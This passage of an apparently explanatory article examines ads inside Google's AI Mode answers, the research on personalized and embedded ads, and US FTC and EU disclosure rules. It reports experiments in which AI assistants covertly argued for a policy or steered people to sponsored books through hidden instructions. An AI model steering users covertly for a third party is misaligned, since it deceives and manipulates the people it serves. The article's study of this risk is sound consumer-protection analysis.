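The best evidence on repeated exposure comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI assistant covertly argued for or against a universal basic income when a conversation gave it an opportunity. After eight weeks, the effect on people's views was small.

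This is mildly reassuring, but the persuasion was seldom repeated. Fewer than half of the people assigned to covert persuasion had a conversation in which the assistant argued its side, and the average was about 1.2 such conversations. Opinions on a national policy may also be harder to change than which of two similar coffeemakers someone chooses. The experiment is better evidence that hidden persuasion is hard to deliver often in ordinary use than that frequent commercial messages have no effect.

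Older research on personalized ads is mixed. One study in the review *Online Behavioral Advertising* (2025) found that Facebook ads based on a person's interests got more clicks than ads that weren't personalized. Ads that also used age, gender and location got fewer. In another study, banner ads showing items from a person's shopping cart got more clicks than ads showing items the person had only viewed, but only when the person trusted the retailer.

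If this applies to AI Mode, ads based on someone's hotel booking could do well if they seem helpful but backfire if they seem to use too much personal information. People's trust in both Google and the advertiser would matter. The chatbot in Tang and colleagues' study personalized its ads using at most half an hour of conversation, and the experiment had no comparison group with unpersonalized ads. No published study appears to have tested ads in AI answers that draw on a person's email or photos.

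### The case for relevant ads

Google argues that a good ad is part of a good answer. Vidhya Srinivasan, who leads its ads and commerce business, said in May 2026 that because people can now ask Google anything, "the best ads must be answers". A person who asks for a coffeemaker wants to buy one, and an ad may show them a suitable model, a discount or a shop they wouldn't have found.

Some people in advertising find the criticism puzzling. Reed Donaldson, who works in business development at QuinStreet, wrote on LinkedIn that ads are everywhere and that Google moves irrelevant ones down the list, MediaPost reported. He asked why a brand shouldn't be able to pay to promote a product that meets a real need. Google can also point to its labels, since it says the larger "Sponsored results" heading in ordinary search made the top of the page easier to navigate in its tests.

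Even researchers who worry about AI advertising accept part of this. Qiu and Mei write that people with limited time may benefit when a system surfaces relevant products and summarizes credible evidence about them. They define commercial influence as the difference between how likely a product is to be recommended or chosen with the promotion and without it:

influence = P(product, with promotion) − P(product, without promotion).

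If 5% of people would choose a coffeemaker without the ad and 8% choose it with the ad, the ad's influence is three percentage points. That figure doesn't measure whether the extra buyers are better off, since they may have found a machine they prefer or paid more for a worse one.

A relevant ad may still not show the product that suits the user best. An ad auction can favor a suitable product over an unsuitable one, but it includes only products whose sellers bid, so it can leave out the best coffeemaker for a particular person.

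### The concern about borrowed trust

Critics argue that an AI answer makes the ads around it seem more credible. Juozas Kaziukenas, who found the sponsored coffeemaker in May, wrote that ads in the middle of a conversation influence how people read the answer, even if they don't change the answer itself. According to PPC Land, a reader could easily assume that the reviewers cited in the answer, such as Serious Eats, had also recommended the paid product, because it had the same kind of picture, price and star rating as the products around it.

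MediaPost reported that the analyst Debra Aho Williamson was more concerned about the text under the ad, which appeared to be AI-written, because it blended paid and unpaid material. *Advertising in AI Models*, a commentary in the *Journal of Public Policy and Marketing*, warns that companies could use hidden instructions to shape whole conversations without users knowing.

The evidence supports some of these concerns more than others. Liao and colleagues' results fit the idea that ads are more effective inside an answer, since people recognized them less often there. The book experiment shows that hidden instructions are a serious risk in principle, but there is no sign that AI Mode uses them to promote advertisers. The case for concern is weakest for a labeled block below the answer, because readers can more easily tell where Google's advice stops.

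The book experiment also suggests that steering people doesn't always harm them. Participants kept their books at about the same rate whether or not the assistant had persuaded them. The sponsored books were selected at random, so the steering wasn't designed to find people a better match. They may have seemed about equally happy because a popular catalog contains many books that a given reader would enjoy. Choosing the wrong SEO agency or credit card could cost much more, and a $1 offer is a crude way to measure satisfaction.

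### Disclosure rules in the United States

The main US rule is the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices, which bars companies from misleading people about what is an ad. FTC guidance explains how labels can prevent this. Tang and Shin put the rule less precisely, writing that FTC regulations make words such as "ad" and "sponsored" mandatory.

In 2013, FTC staff wrote to Google and other search companies that people ordinarily expect search engines to rank unpaid results by relevance, not payment. The staff advised the companies to set ads apart visually and label them explicitly, with labels large enough to notice and close to the ads. For a block of ads, they recommended putting the label in the upper left corner. The letter applied the same principle to newer forms of search, including voice assistants.

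The block in Patel's screenshot seems to fit this advice fairly well, because a line separates it from the answer and the label comes first. A paid item in the middle of a recommendation list is harder to defend, because apart from its label it looks like the unpaid items.

The FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising (ads that resemble the material around them) is more relevant to that format. The agency looks at the overall impression an ad makes on a reasonable person, so an ad can be deceptive about its source even if every claim about the product is true. The more an ad resembles the surrounding material, the more it needs a clear disclosure. Experiments on whether people recognize ads could therefore be evidence in a case. If most people took a labeled item for an unpaid recommendation, Google couldn't rely on the label alone.

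Neither document accounts for text that a search company's AI writes around an ad. The FTC's guide to native advertising warns that people may take "Sponsored by" a company to mean that the company paid for the content but didn't write it. That would be true of an AI explainer, but people might not realize that Google wrote it and usually earns money if they click. A heading such as "Google's AI wrote this description for an ad" would make both points clear.

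It is also unclear who would be responsible for a false explainer, and there doesn't appear to be a ruling yet. Advertisers are normally responsible for their own claims, but they can't edit this text. The FTC has also taken action against companies that helped advertisers create deceptive ads, and Google's AI writes the explainer.

### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific than the FTC's guidance. It requires online platforms to mark each ad prominently in real time and to name the company it promotes and, if different, the company that paid for it. Platforms must also let people easily see the main criteria used to show them the ad and, where possible, how to change those criteria.

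This article of the Act refers to online platforms, but the Act classes Google Search separately as a very large online search engine, so it is debatable whether the article covers search ads directly. The Act does clearly require Google Search to keep a public archive of its ads and to assess and reduce serious risks from its service, including its advertising systems.

EU consumer law covers much of the gap. It requires companies that provide search results to clearly disclose paid ads and any payment for a higher ranking. A sponsored coffeemaker in an AI Mode list would probably need a clear label under this rule, no matter how Google classified the service. Google hasn't announced AI Mode ads in any EU country, so the question is still theoretical.

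AI explainers may also count as part of the ad under the Digital Services Act. The act defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message and that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. Google could argue that the advertiser pays for its own headline and link, and that the explainer is independent commentary. A regulator could answer that the explainer appears only because someone bought the ad, and that readers see the two as a single promotion.

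If the explainer is part of the ad, the "Sponsored" label has to cover it visibly, and Google would have good reason to keep it in the public archive with the rest of the ad. Researchers could then check what Google's AI generates about advertisers. If the explainer isn't part of the ad, putting it under the label is harder to justify, because the label marks it as advertising.
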